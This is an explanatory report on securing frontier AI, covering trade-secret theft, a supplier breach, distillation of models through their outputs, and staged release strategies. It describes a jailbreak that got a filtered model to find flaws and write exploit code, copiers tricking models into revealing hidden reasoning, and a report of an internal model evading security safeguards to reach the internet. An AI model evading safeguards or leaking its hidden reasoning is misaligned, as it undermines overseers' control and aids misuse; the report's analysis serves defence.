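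Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, used access he already had to copy more than two thousand pages of confidential material to his personal Google Cloud account over about eleven months in 2022 and 2023, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The documents described Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of them into a supercomputer for training models. During this time, he discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and began founding another. He told investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. Less than two weeks before resigning in December 2023, he downloaded the files to his own computer.

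A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts because prosecutors had not proved that Ding meant to benefit the Chinese government or knew that he would (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). The theft convictions stood. A court sentenced Ding to one year minus a day in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). He is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

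The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. If so, the case suggests that the controls of the time were weak, since a feeble effort was enough to remove thousands of pages. Google detected the copying and reported it, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*, but could not undo the loss. Several of RAND's level 3 measures address this kind of theft, including software that blocks suspicious transfers and monitoring for unusual access to files.

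The extent of the harm is less clear. Ding's lawyer told the jury that Ding had never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). Toner also points out that chip designs are of limited use to a thief without access to the most advanced factories, most of which belong to one Taiwanese company. The software may be easier to reuse.

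The third loss happened at Mercor, a supplier that recruits experts in fields such as medicine and law to produce training data. Its customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). In spring 2026, attackers got in through a poisoned version of LiteLLM, a free software library that connects applications to AI services, and reportedly took four terabytes of data, including source code and database records. Material on a leak site allegedly included internal messages and videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems, according to *AI Startup Mercor, Which Works With Open AI and Anthropic* (Alger, 2026). The hacking group Lapsus$ claimed the attack, according to *Supply Chain Attack on LiteLLM Exposes AI Data, Disrupts Industry Partnerships* (OECD, 2026).

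After the breach, Meta suspended its work with Mercor, and OpenAI and Anthropic began investigations. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) describes the breach as exposing the methods used to train leading models. Toner says, more cautiously, that much of the stolen data could probably help train advanced AI. Even data that doesn't describe a training method may be revealing, because the tasks a developer pays experts to complete suggest which skills it is trying to teach its model.

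Mercor held material for several competing developers, so a single break-in could expose all of them, however well each had separated its own teams. A developer can reduce this risk by giving each supplier only part of a project and holding suppliers to its own security requirements. RAND's level 3 also includes using fixed versions of outside software and reviewing updates before installing them, which might have kept out the poisoned library.

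### Publishing, changing jobs and vetting

Publishing a research paper shares an insight with everyone, including the people a developer most wants to keep it from. But withholding the paper doesn't always protect the idea. RAND gives the example of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Once such a model is on sale, outsiders can notice this approach and try to reproduce it. Other methods, such as a subtle training trick, may leave no visible sign in the finished product.

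RAND lists considerations that could guide a decision about what to publish, such as whether the insight makes a dangerous capability easier to obtain and how soon another team would find it anyway. Elaborate secrecy may be worthwhile for an idea that could stay unique for years, but hardly for one that others will discover within weeks. A developer can also publish a result without explaining how it was achieved, or delay the paper until the insight has lost most of its commercial value. Review has to cover drafts, grant applications and conference talks as well, because they can contain the same information as finished papers.

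Staff who change jobs are harder to manage because they keep what they have learned, even after the company closes their accounts, recovers their laptops and reminds them of their confidentiality agreements. RAND adds that they may not realise which parts of their knowledge are secret. Exit interviews can make this clearer. Dividing knowledge of a system among staff helps more, because someone who knew only one part can't take the rest to a competitor.

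Vetting is meant to identify risky people before they gain access. RAND suggests background checks for sensitive roles at level 3 and something close to government clearance at level 5. Even careful checks may miss someone a foreign intelligence service has spent many years preparing for the job, which is one reason RAND also relies on compartments. Toner told the Senate committee that state employment laws may discourage companies from vetting and monitoring staff intensively, and asked Congress to consider removing such barriers.

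### What secrecy costs

The most obvious drawback of strict security is slower research. RAND's experts mostly accepted that strict measures would be expensive and that strong security was necessary against capable attackers, but they disagreed about whether the protection justified the expense in particular companies. RAND does not estimate how much any security level would slow research. If the rules slowed a developer by a quarter, for example, it would make only 18 months' worth of progress in two years. The rules would then increase its lead only if they set its rivals back by more than six months over the same period. The slowdown matters less when the aim is to keep a dangerous skill from small groups.

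Strict rules could also make it harder to recruit and keep researchers. Many want to publish, travel and talk to colleagues elsewhere, and few are likely to welcome living on site. If they leave for a competitor with looser rules, they take their knowledge with them, which is the kind of loss the security programme was meant to prevent. This is a good reason to reserve the harshest restrictions for a small number of insights.

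Excluding foreign staff would be especially damaging. RAND's level 5 limits some insights to people cleared under a single country's system, such as cleared Americans. Toner says foreign nationals contribute enormously to American AI and wants companies to assess individuals instead of adopting broad anti-immigrant measures. Ding's case doesn't justify a broad ban either. The judge found no indication at trial that Ding's colleagues in China had ties to the government, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). Citizenship also doesn't guarantee loyalty. RAND's examples of insiders who spied include Ana Montes and Robert Hanssen, both Americans who worked in national security.

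Finally, secrecy can make it harder for outsiders to judge whether a developer is acting safely. Toner replies that most of what governments and the public need to know is not a trade secret. She proposes that developers share the results of tests for dangerous capabilities, the goals they train models to pursue, their reasons for thinking their precautions are sufficient, and how far AI is automating their own research. None of this requires publishing a model's architecture, training recipe or full dataset. Developers could give more sensitive details to the government, or let an independent auditor examine them inside the company under a confidentiality agreement. Toner adds that these details are already stored on company systems where spies might reach them, so the added risk depends on how securely the recipient stores them.

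Her reply is convincing for test results and stated goals, but weaker where an auditor can't judge whether a company's precautions work without knowing how it trained the model. The auditor will then need access to real secrets, and the company will have to treat the auditor as another person who could leak them.

Some security measures could also discourage employees from reporting dangers. One is monitoring the content of staff communications, which RAND suggests at level 4. RAND places whistleblower protection at level 2, so a company that follows the levels in order would have it before the monitoring began. Toner also wants legal protection for whistleblowers, because existing laws mainly cover reports of illegal conduct, and a developer can take serious risks with AI without breaking the law.

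## How training on a model's outputs copies its capabilities

A developer can guard its weights and research secrets, but it still has to show customers its model's answers. Another developer can collect those answers and train its own model on them, which is called distillation. The model that supplies the answers is the teacher, and the model trained on them is the student. How much the student improves depends mainly on how good it already was and how much of the teacher's reasoning the student's developer can collect.

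### Matching the teacher's probabilities

Distillation began as a way to shrink models that needed too much computation to run. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) builds on the fact that a model assigns a probability to every answer, including the wrong ones. A model shown a photo of a BMW gives "garbage truck" a very small probability and "carrot" a far smaller one. These probabilities contain information about which things resemble each other that is missing from the label "BMW".

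The difficulty is that a good model is usually so confident that its small probabilities barely affect the student's training. Hinton and colleagues therefore flatten them first. The model calculates a raw score vᵢ for each possible answer i, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(vᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(vⱼ / T)

The temperature, T, is normally 1. Suppose the scores are 10 for "car", 4 for "truck" and 0 for "carrot". At a temperature of 1 the probabilities are 99.7%, 0.25% and 0.005%. At a temperature of 5 they are 70%, 21% and 9%, so the student gets a much clearer signal that a car is more like a truck than like a carrot.

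The student trains on the same examples at the same temperature. An algorithm adjusts its weights to reduce this loss, a number that measures how far its outputs are from the desired ones:

Loss = −λ T² Σᵢ pᵢ log qᵢ − (1 − λ) log q*

Here qᵢ is the student's probability for answer i at temperature T, and q* is its probability for the correct answer at temperature 1. The first term is smallest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. The second rewards the student for giving the correct answer a high probability, and works best with a small weight, so λ is close to 1. Raising the temperature weakens the first term's effect on training by a factor of about T², and multiplying that term by T² restores the balance between the two. After training, the student runs at temperature 1.

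Hinton and colleagues tested this on images of handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test set, and a smaller one trained in the ordinary way made 146. The same small network made 74 when it also learned to match the large one's probabilities. They then removed every 3 from the small network's training images. After they corrected a single number that made the network answer "3" too rarely, it recognised 98.6% of the threes in the test. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the probabilities that the large network gave to "3" for images of other digits.

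Researchers still disagree about why distillation works so well. Xie, Schmidt and Duchi (2026) analysed simple models in *Two mathematical models of knowledge distillation* and concluded that the teacher's outputs make training easier, so the student reaches a good solution sooner, though not necessarily a better one. If this also holds for language models, distillation mainly saves a copier time and computing power.

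### Learning from text alone

A customer who uses a language model through an API generally gets text, without the full set of probabilities behind it. Hinton's method is therefore unavailable, as the AI researcher Nathan Lambert points out in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*. The copier instead treats the teacher's text as a set of worked examples. For a prompt x and a teacher's answer made up of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, the student minimises the cross-entropy loss:

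Loss = −Σₜ log q(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

At each position, the student assigns a probability to the teacher's actual next token, based on the prompt and the teacher's text so far. A probability of 90% adds 0.1 to the loss, while a probability of 1% adds 4.6 and makes training change the student much more. This is the same procedure as ordinary fine-tuning, except that a model wrote the examples.

Text contains less information than the teacher's probabilities. If the teacher was 60% likely to continue with "because", 30% with "since" and 10% with "as", the copier sees only the word the teacher happened to choose. With enough samples, the average loss approaches what the full probabilities would give. Lu (2025) notes in *On-Policy Distillation* that sampled text is in this sense an unbiased estimate of the teacher's behaviour. But the copier has to pay for the samples, and the provider may notice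 the traffic. A practical advantage of using text is that the two models don't need to divide words into the same tokens.

A second loss is that the student trains only on situations the teacher reached. Lu compares this to learning chess by watching a grandmaster, whose games rarely reach the positions a beginner ends up in. If the student makes an early mistake that the teacher never makes, it has no example of how to recover. To address this, the student can write its own answers while the teacher scores every token, but this normally requires the teacher's probabilities.

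The third loss is often the most serious. Providers commonly hide a reasoning model's steps or show only a summary. Without the reasoning behind a correct answer, a student model has little to learn from except the answer itself.

### Four ways to use a stronger model

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), an American think tank, distinguishes four uses of a stronger model in *Adversarial Distillation* (2026).

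The first is producing synthetic training data, meaning examples written by a model. The copier prompts the teacher for problems, solutions, conversations or records of tasks, and trains the student on them. The copier chooses what to ask for, so a company whose model is weak at programming can collect mostly programming examples. Lambert considers synthetic data arguably the most useful day-to-day method of improving any model, including models unconnected to a rival's.

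The second is collecting reasoning traces, the step-by-step text a model produces before its answer. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* explains that these traces can reveal information the final answer leaves out. Where the provider hides them, a copier may try to trick the model into repeating them. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from an industry body, describes a less direct approach, in which the copier supplies its own chain of reasoning and asks the stronger model to criticise and improve it.

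The third use is data cleaning, in which the stronger model finds duplicates, junk and subtle errors in a large collection of text or solutions that the copier already has. The stronger model may write very little even when it reads a great deal, sometimes just "keep" or "discard", so the student can benefit without training on any sentence the stronger model wrote.

In the fourth use, the stronger model scores the student's attempts during reinforcement learning. A copier can also ask the teacher to explain its scores. According to the Frontier Model Forum, these explanations reveal the teacher's standards and how it spots mistakes, and are useful training data.

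### Why grading may matter more for long tasks

A simple program can check the answer to a short arithmetic problem. CNAS contrasts this with converting an entire codebase into another programming language while keeping every feature working, where only a very capable model or an expensive human can judge whether the attempt succeeded. CNAS expects grading by a stronger model to have a very different effect on problems that take 10 million tokens to solve than on those that take 10,000.

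Imitation is also less effective for long tasks. If a student model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of making a mistake at each step, it completes 100 steps without a mistake about 90% of the time, but 5,000 steps less than 1% of the time. To finish the longer task, it has to notice its mistakes and recover from them. It learns to do this mostly from its own attempts, which someone or something has to grade.

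Lambert disagrees that grading is important at present. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, he argues that model graders are unreliable, that nobody can afford to use the strongest models as graders throughout reinforcement learning, and that the main benefit comes from fine-tuning on a teacher's text. Estimates for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model released in January 2025, support his point about cost. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* assumes about 8,000 training steps, each with 1,024 questions and 64 attempts per question, for a total of 524 million attempts. Anthropic detected about 150,000 exchanges between DeepSeek and Anthropic's Claude models, some of them for grading. Even if all of them had been for grading, at one attempt per exchange they could have covered only 0.03% of a training run that size. Epoch AI's figure for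 the number of questions is a guess and could easily be twice the true one, but the share would then still be only about 0.06%.

A copier can reduce the cost of grading by having the teacher grade a small sample and then training a cheaper grader on those grades. Lambert thinks DeepSeek may have been doing something similar, or just running a small experiment. The strongest graders could be worth their price on longer tasks, where each attempt uses so much computing that a wrong grade is expensive. CNAS's expectation is therefore reasonable, but no public experiment has measured the effect.

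### What the copier still has to supply

Distillation cannot recover the teacher's weights, because many different sets of weights can produce the same answers and the student usually has a different size and design. The student also learns mainly what the prompts bring out of the teacher. According to Lambert, finding good prompts is now often the hardest part of building a fine-tuning set, especially prompts that come with a working environment where a model can later practise the task.

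The copier also needs a strong base model, which pre-training produces. DeepSeek built R1 on V3, which had trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Epoch AI estimates that the later training to turn V3 into R1 took only about $1 million of computing, roughly a fifth of what V3 had needed, and thinks that producing the strong base model was most of the difficulty. Reinforcement learning works better on a strong base model because the model solves more problems at the outset and so gets useful feedback sooner. A copier can download an open-weight base model instead of training its own, but a weak or small one limits what the student can learn.

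Distillation doesn't remove the need for computing power either. In reinforcement learning, the student model has to generate its own attempts, because another model's attempts don't show what the student tends to get wrong. Lambert says that generating these attempts takes most of the computing, and that a fine-tuning set is only the start of a long process of filtering, further fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

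Distillation does save the copier the computing needed to create the examples. The provider's chips do that work, and the copier pays by the token instead of buying a cluster. *Distillation Scaling Laws*, by Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, studied when distillation is worthwhile, using models with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters, as Import AI (2025) reports. Within limits, distillation beat ordinary training if the teacher already existed or would serve many students. If a teacher had to be trained for a single student, it was generally better to train the student directly. Someone copying through an API meets the first condition, because another company has already paid for the teacher. But the students in this study learned from the teacher's full probabilities rather than its text alone, so the result may be too optimistic for copying from text.

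### How many tokens the copiers collected

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had over 16 million exchanges with Claude through fraudulent accounts. Lambert estimated the total at 150 to 400 billion tokens, which works out at about 9,400 to 25,000 per exchange.

CNAS compares this with the data that DeepSeek used to fine-tune R1, which Epoch AI estimated at 6.4 billion tokens by assuming that each of the 800,000 examples had 8,000 tokens. An equal split of the tokens from Claude would give each of the three companies 50 to 133 billion, or 8 to 21 times R1's set. That is about one order of magnitude, so CNAS exaggerates when it says that each company's share would exceed R1's set "by orders of magnitude".

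The companies also split the exchanges very unevenly. The table multiplies the number of exchanges that Anthropic reported for each company by the same range of tokens per exchange.

| Company | Exchanges | Estimated tokens | Compared with R1's fine-tuning set |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 1.4–3.8 billion | 0.2–0.6 times |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 32–85 billion | 5–13 times |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 122–325 billion | 19–51 times |

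DeepSeek, the best known of the three, collected less data than its R1 set contained. Lambert expected this to have a negligible effect on its next model, but he thought the amounts the other two took could meaningfully improve a model. For comparison, the fine-tuning set for Olmo 3, an open model he worked on, had 20 billion tokens, and he considered a set ten times larger very reasonable.

These figures are rough. The number of tokens per exchange is Lambert's assumption, and Epoch AI later put R1's set at about 4 billion tokens, which would raise every multiple in the table by 60%. But much of the text may never have become training data. Cleaning uses up many tokens to produce a few good ones, and in a long programming session each request may repeat most of the earlier conversation. Quality also matters, and Lambert notes that researchers have often found that a particular teacher's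 outputs made their student worse, for reasons that are hard to predict.

### What students gained in experiments

DeepSeek provided one of the clearest measurements when it used R1's outputs to train several sizes of Qwen2.5, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Epoch AI compared the models' scores on AIME (a mathematics competition), MATH (competition-style problems) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions).

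| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Active parameters are the weights that a model uses for each token; R1 has 671 billion weights in total. The 32-billion-parameter student came within ten points of the teacher on all three tests. The smallest student kept most of the teacher's score on MATH but little more than a third of it on AIME. Epoch AI says these students learned from R1's full probabilities, but Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) says DeepSeek trained them on text. If so, the results are more relevant to copying through an API.

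Epoch AI also estimated that, without distillation, the students would have needed several times as much pre-training to reach the same scores on GPQA, and hundreds of times as much, or more, on MATH. The large difference suggests that distillation works much better for some narrow skills than for general ability. For a broad range of skills, Epoch AI guesses that distillation reduces the computing needed several-fold, probably less than tenfold, but calls its evidence weak.

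Several experiments in 2026 used commercial models as teachers. *The Distillation Game* (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a small open-weight model from Meta, on step-by-step solutions from GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. A control version was trained on questions and final answers only. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the student scored 0.8% before training, 3.4% with answers only, and 52% to 55% with full solutions. On the harder MATH problems, it went from 1% to 11% with answers only, and to between 12% and 16% with full solutions. Seeing the teacher's steps therefore helped much more on the easy problems than on the hard ones. The starting scores are so low that some of the gain probably came from learning how to lay out an answer. Summaries of the reasoning helped less than full solutions but still noticeably improved the student's scores.

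*Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) tested whether a student model can be trained on its own answers when the teacher supplies only text. The teacher was a GPT-5.2 model and the student was Qwen3-4B, with its step-by-step reasoning mode turned off. The best method, which used rubrics (lists of marking criteria) to guide the training, raised the student's score from 24% to 65% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics exam, and from 21% to 59% on the 2025 AIME. Scores on science questions, health questions and instruction-following rose by less than two points. The gains look specific to mathematics, although the student already scored above 83% on two of these three other tests and so had less room to improve on them.

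The student's improvement also depends on how the developer trains it. In the same experiment, another method that used only the teacher's text raised the 2024 AIME score by 3 points, compared with 41 for the best method. A company that buys the same answers as a more skilled competitor may therefore improve its model much less.

Three studies looked at reasoning traces more closely. *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) describes a student trained to carry out tasks on websites. It succeeded on 41.5% of tasks in the WebArena benchmark after training on the teacher's actions and reasoning, and on 33.6% without the reasoning. Its success rate fell to 31.0% when the researchers cut off each passage of reasoning at 500 characters, and to 26.8% at 250 characters. Cut-off reasoning was worse than none, perhaps because the student learned to stop partway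 too. The researchers also tried a teacher with a larger allowance for thinking, and its student succeeded on only 24.4% of tasks. They think this teacher did more of its thinking internally and wrote out less of it.

The second study, *DistillGuard* (2026), used a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters as the teacher and one with 7 billion as the student. Removing the reasoning cut the measured effectiveness of distillation on a mathematics test to 46% of its normal level. It made almost no difference on the other two benchmarks, one of which tests programming. For the programming tasks, the finished code may already have contained most of what the student needed.

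OpenAI found that reasoning traces can matter for programming as well. Its *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November 2026, describes an experiment on coding and defensive security work. Student models trained on the exact traces did better than those trained on high-level summaries, even after some reinforcement learning, according to O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*. OpenAI has a commercial interest in hiding its traces, but the result agrees with the web-agent study.

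A student can also improve for reasons that have little to do with the teacher's ability. Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026), in *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*, trained a model for financial reasoning on the outputs of DeepSeek V4 Flash. As a control, they trained another version on the model's own outputs, and it reached the same score. Comparing only the scores before and after distillation may therefore overstate how much the student gained from the teacher.

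These results are strong evidence that distillation can quickly transfer specific skills to small models. They are less informative about a leading Chinese developer, which starts with a much larger and better model and adds extensive reinforcement learning. Lambert expects distillation to be most useful when such a developer enters a field where it is far behind, because a few good examples can get training started. He also says the strongest model is often not the best teacher, and a smaller one can work better. If so, withholding only the best model may not prevent much distillation.

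### Why ordinary customers look like copiers

AI companies distil their own models all the time. Toner told the Senate committee that Google makes its fast, cheap Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models. *Distilled Pretraining* (Goyal, Lopez-Paz and Ahuja, 2026) gives Meta's Llama 3.2 and Google's Gemma as examples of model families pre-trained using distillation. Quanta Magazine reports that Google, OpenAI and Amazon sell distillation as a service. A customer might use it to make a small model that sorts support emails as well as a large one, at a fraction of the price.

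Academics also train on the outputs of commercial models. Toner says that people largely accept this as long as the researchers aren't building a commercial competitor. Whether distillation is authorised therefore depends on the provider's terms and the customer's intentions, although the method is the same either way.

Each of the four uses has innocent versions that involve no distillation. A company testing a new chatbot may ask a strong model to grade 50,000 of its answers. A hospital may use one to find errors in a database, and a teacher may ask for step-by-step solutions to hundreds of mathematics problems. The provider sees the prompts and its own replies, but not whether the customer later trains a model on them. The Frontier Model Forum considers this overlap between innocent use and distillation a significant technical obstacle to detection. Toner warns that many ways of restricting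 copying would probably also flag legitimate activity and make the models harder for normal customers to use.

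## Deciding who may use a new model, and when

A provider that struggles to tell which customers are copying its model can still decide who may use a new one. It can confine the model to its own staff, admit a few outside organisations, sell filtered access to everyone, let customers adjust the model, or publish the weights. It can also start with narrow access and widen it later. Narrowing access again gets harder as more people rely on the model, and is impossible once the weights are public.

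### The release options

| Option | What outsiders receive | Routes it opens | Can the developer undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | Nothing | Theft of the weights; know-how that staff take elsewhere | Yes, unless a thief already has a copy |
| Vetted access | Outputs, often with lighter filters | Copying or misuse by approved users, or by anyone who gets into their accounts | Mostly, but collected outputs are gone for good |
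| General API access with safeguards | Filtered outputs | Large-scale distillation; misuse by people who get past the filters | Mostly, but many more customers lose a service |
| API access with fine-tuning | Filtered outputs, and a custom version on the provider's computers | The same, plus misuse of versions that customers have trained to stop refusing | Mostly; the provider can also delete the custom versions |
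| Open weights | The whole model | Unfiltered use, derivative models, and distillation from full probabilities | No |

In 2022, the governance researcher Toby Shevlane gave an early statement of the idea behind the three middle options, which he called "structured access". He proposed that developers let people interact with an AI system at arm's length instead of giving them software to run on their own machines, so that safe uses stay available while dangerous ones are prevented. This requires developers to restrict how people use the system and to stop them from modifying or reverse-engineering it to escape those restrictions. Developers can do both far better with a cloud service than with a downloaded file. Distillation partly gets around the restrictions, because the copier ends up with a separate model that the provider can't control.

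If a company keeps a model internal, outsiders can't collect its outputs to copy it, but the company may still fail to control it. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet.

Under vetted access, the developer depends on its partners' security as well as its own. Anyone who takes over a partner's account gets the partner's level of access, which may be to the model without most of its filters. The contractors who gained access to Mythos Preview in April needed only an API key.

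In fine-tuning, a customer supplies worked examples, and the provider trains a custom version of the model on them and runs it. The customer never receives the weights, so fine-tuning adds little to the risk that the model will be copied. The main new danger is that a few harmful examples can undo much of a model's refusal training. A provider can screen the examples, test the custom version before switching it on, or offer fine-tuning only to customers it has vetted.

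A provider can close an API quickly. In June 2026 Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every customer when a US export-control order took effect, and began restoring them about two weeks later. But closing an API doesn't recover the answers people have already saved.

### One model, two products

Anthropic had released those two models on 9 June 2026, combining two of the options. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Fable 5 went to the general public with the strongest safeguards the company had ever used. Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, went to a small number of Project Glasswing partners for defensive security work. Selected life-science researchers also received Mythos 5, according to Liputan6.

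Much of the difference comes from classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each exchange and block it if the request or the answer looks harmful. Fable 5's classifiers block clearly harmful requests, such as building a chain of software exploits (working attacks on flaws). They also block ambiguous ones, such as finding security flaws, which defenders need to do too, and many requests that are probably innocent, which Anthropic calls the safety margin. Because of this margin, a jailbreak (a prompt that gets past the safeguards) may only get answers to requests within it, and nothing dangerous.

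Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and knew this would frustrate honest users. When the classifiers block a request, the older and weaker Opus 4.8 answers it instead. FoxxeLabs' *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5, First Public Mythos Model* lists cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation as the subjects that trigger this switch.

Within three days of the launch, the US government learned that Amazon researchers had found a way past the safeguards. Their prompts got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic tested other models and found that weaker ones could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tried could write the same demonstration. If Anthropic is right, the bypass gave nobody a new capability. Anthropic had an interest in that conclusion, but it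 named the models, so others can repeat the test.

Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. It also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic says testers at the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation agreed that both the old and new safeguards were extraordinarily strong. By the end of June, nobody had reported a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour.

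Filters are less suitable for advanced biology. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a researcher who used Claude to build an atlas of venom toxins and a system for optimising them. The stated aim was to find painkillers and antidepressants, but the same system could have been used to design paralysing agents. The classifiers let most of the work through, as Anthropic intended, because it had built them to keep novices from obtaining known biological weapons. The company concluded that a filter can't determine a user's intent in such work, and that the only safe way to offer frontier biology capabilities is through programmes for trusted users.

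Anthropic has kept this split in newer versions while widening access. Anyone has been able to use Fable 5.2 since 9 November, and organisations working on cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2 through two verification programmes, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). These programmes open the less restricted Mythos to more organisations. Anthropic has also revised Fable 5's biology safeguards to block fewer harmless requests, according to its *Claude Fable 5.2*.

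### OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6 at the US government's request. The White House's cyber and science offices asked the company to give the model only to government-approved partners at first, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). It was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

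According to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), OpenAI gave about 20 companies a preview of three versions of GPT-5.6, named Sol, Terra and Luna, on 26 June. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* says that approved organisations could also use versions with relaxed safeguards. Axios reported that the government had approved the participants, whereas OpenAI said only that it had told the government about their participation.

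OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that a staged launch was the best way to release the model widely as soon as possible, according to The Information. OpenAI called its limit voluntary (Fortune, 2026). An executive order earlier that month had told agencies to set up a voluntary scheme that would give the government up to 30 days with a powerful model before its wider release.

The restriction was short-lived, according to Automated Home. A preview of a few weeks gives partners and officials time to look for weaknesses in the model and its safeguards. But it is too short for most organisations to patch their systems, and anyone trying to copy the model can start collecting its outputs on the day general access begins.

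OpenAI also offers a longer-term form of vetted access for security work. Claw Times describes three tiers for the earlier GPT-5.5: ordinary customers got the standard safeguards, verified defenders got more precise ones that allowed work such as malware analysis, and defenders of critical infrastructure could use GPT-5.5-Cyber, which helps with tasks such as testing exploits under controlled conditions. OpenAI made GPT-5.5-Cyber by training a more permissive variant, so it has an extra set of weights to guard. Anthropic instead makes Mythos by removing filters from the model it sells to everyone, though customers may hardly notice the difference between the two approaches.

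### Anthropic's November pause

On 30 November Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models, delaying some launches. According to the passage Johnson quotes, the company had found that its misuse classifiers were not yet good enough for more capable models. The pause will last until the classifiers improve.

The release pause, which concerns models closer to launch, is separate from the six-week training delay in the same essay, which concerns a model that Anthropic has not started to build. Press accounts partly merged the two. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) mentions a release in its title but is mostly about training and regulation. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) confirms that the training delay does not affect models already on sale.

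Anthropic has also limited its own employees' use of one frontier model while it continued testing and improved its monitoring. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using that model to make future models more capable.

The release pause limits diffusion the most, because outsiders can't collect answers from a model they can't use. Slowing the leader's research does much less. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that the training delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, and thinks this is a slight underestimate. A delay in the leader's research also gives other developers time to catch up if they don't slow down too.

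### Did restricted access protect Mythos from copying?

By September 2026, Anthropic had found distillation campaigns by seven Chinese AI developers since its first disclosure in February. All the campaigns targeted generally available models, and Anthropic had observed no attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview. One would expect this if restricted release prevents copying, but other explanations are also plausible.

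The statement covers only what Anthropic noticed. Large campaigns leave traces, such as thousands of linked fake accounts, but someone collecting outputs through an approved partner's account would look like that partner. Anthropic also didn't notice the contractors using Mythos Preview until an outsider tipped it off.

Copiers may also have had little reason to target Mythos 5. It had been out for only about three months, and anyone who wanted coding or reasoning data could get it from Fable 5, which uses the same weights, or from the cheaper Opus models.

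Zhipu's attempts to copy hacking skills support this second explanation. Before releasing GLM 5.3, the company tried to extract these skills from Fable and gave up when the safeguards spoiled the results. Its employees then switched to Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, expressly because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker. This is good evidence that Fable's filters worked, even though anyone could buy the model. It also suggests that one company's precautions achieve less when copiers can turn to a similar model elsewhere.

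Mythos's hacking ability could be copied even if no one attacked Mythos itself. Anthropic found in its own experiments that distilling a frontier model can help a student model acquire dangerous cyber or biological capabilities even if the collected exchanges contain little on those subjects. Fable's answers to ordinary questions might therefore pass on some of the ability that its filters protect. Similar abilities soon appeared in Kimi K3.1 Pro anyway.

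A deliberate test would provide better evidence. Anthropic could let an outside team try to collect training data through a partner's account without warning the staff who monitor that account. It could then measure how much data the team obtained before anyone noticed.

### The case for restricting access

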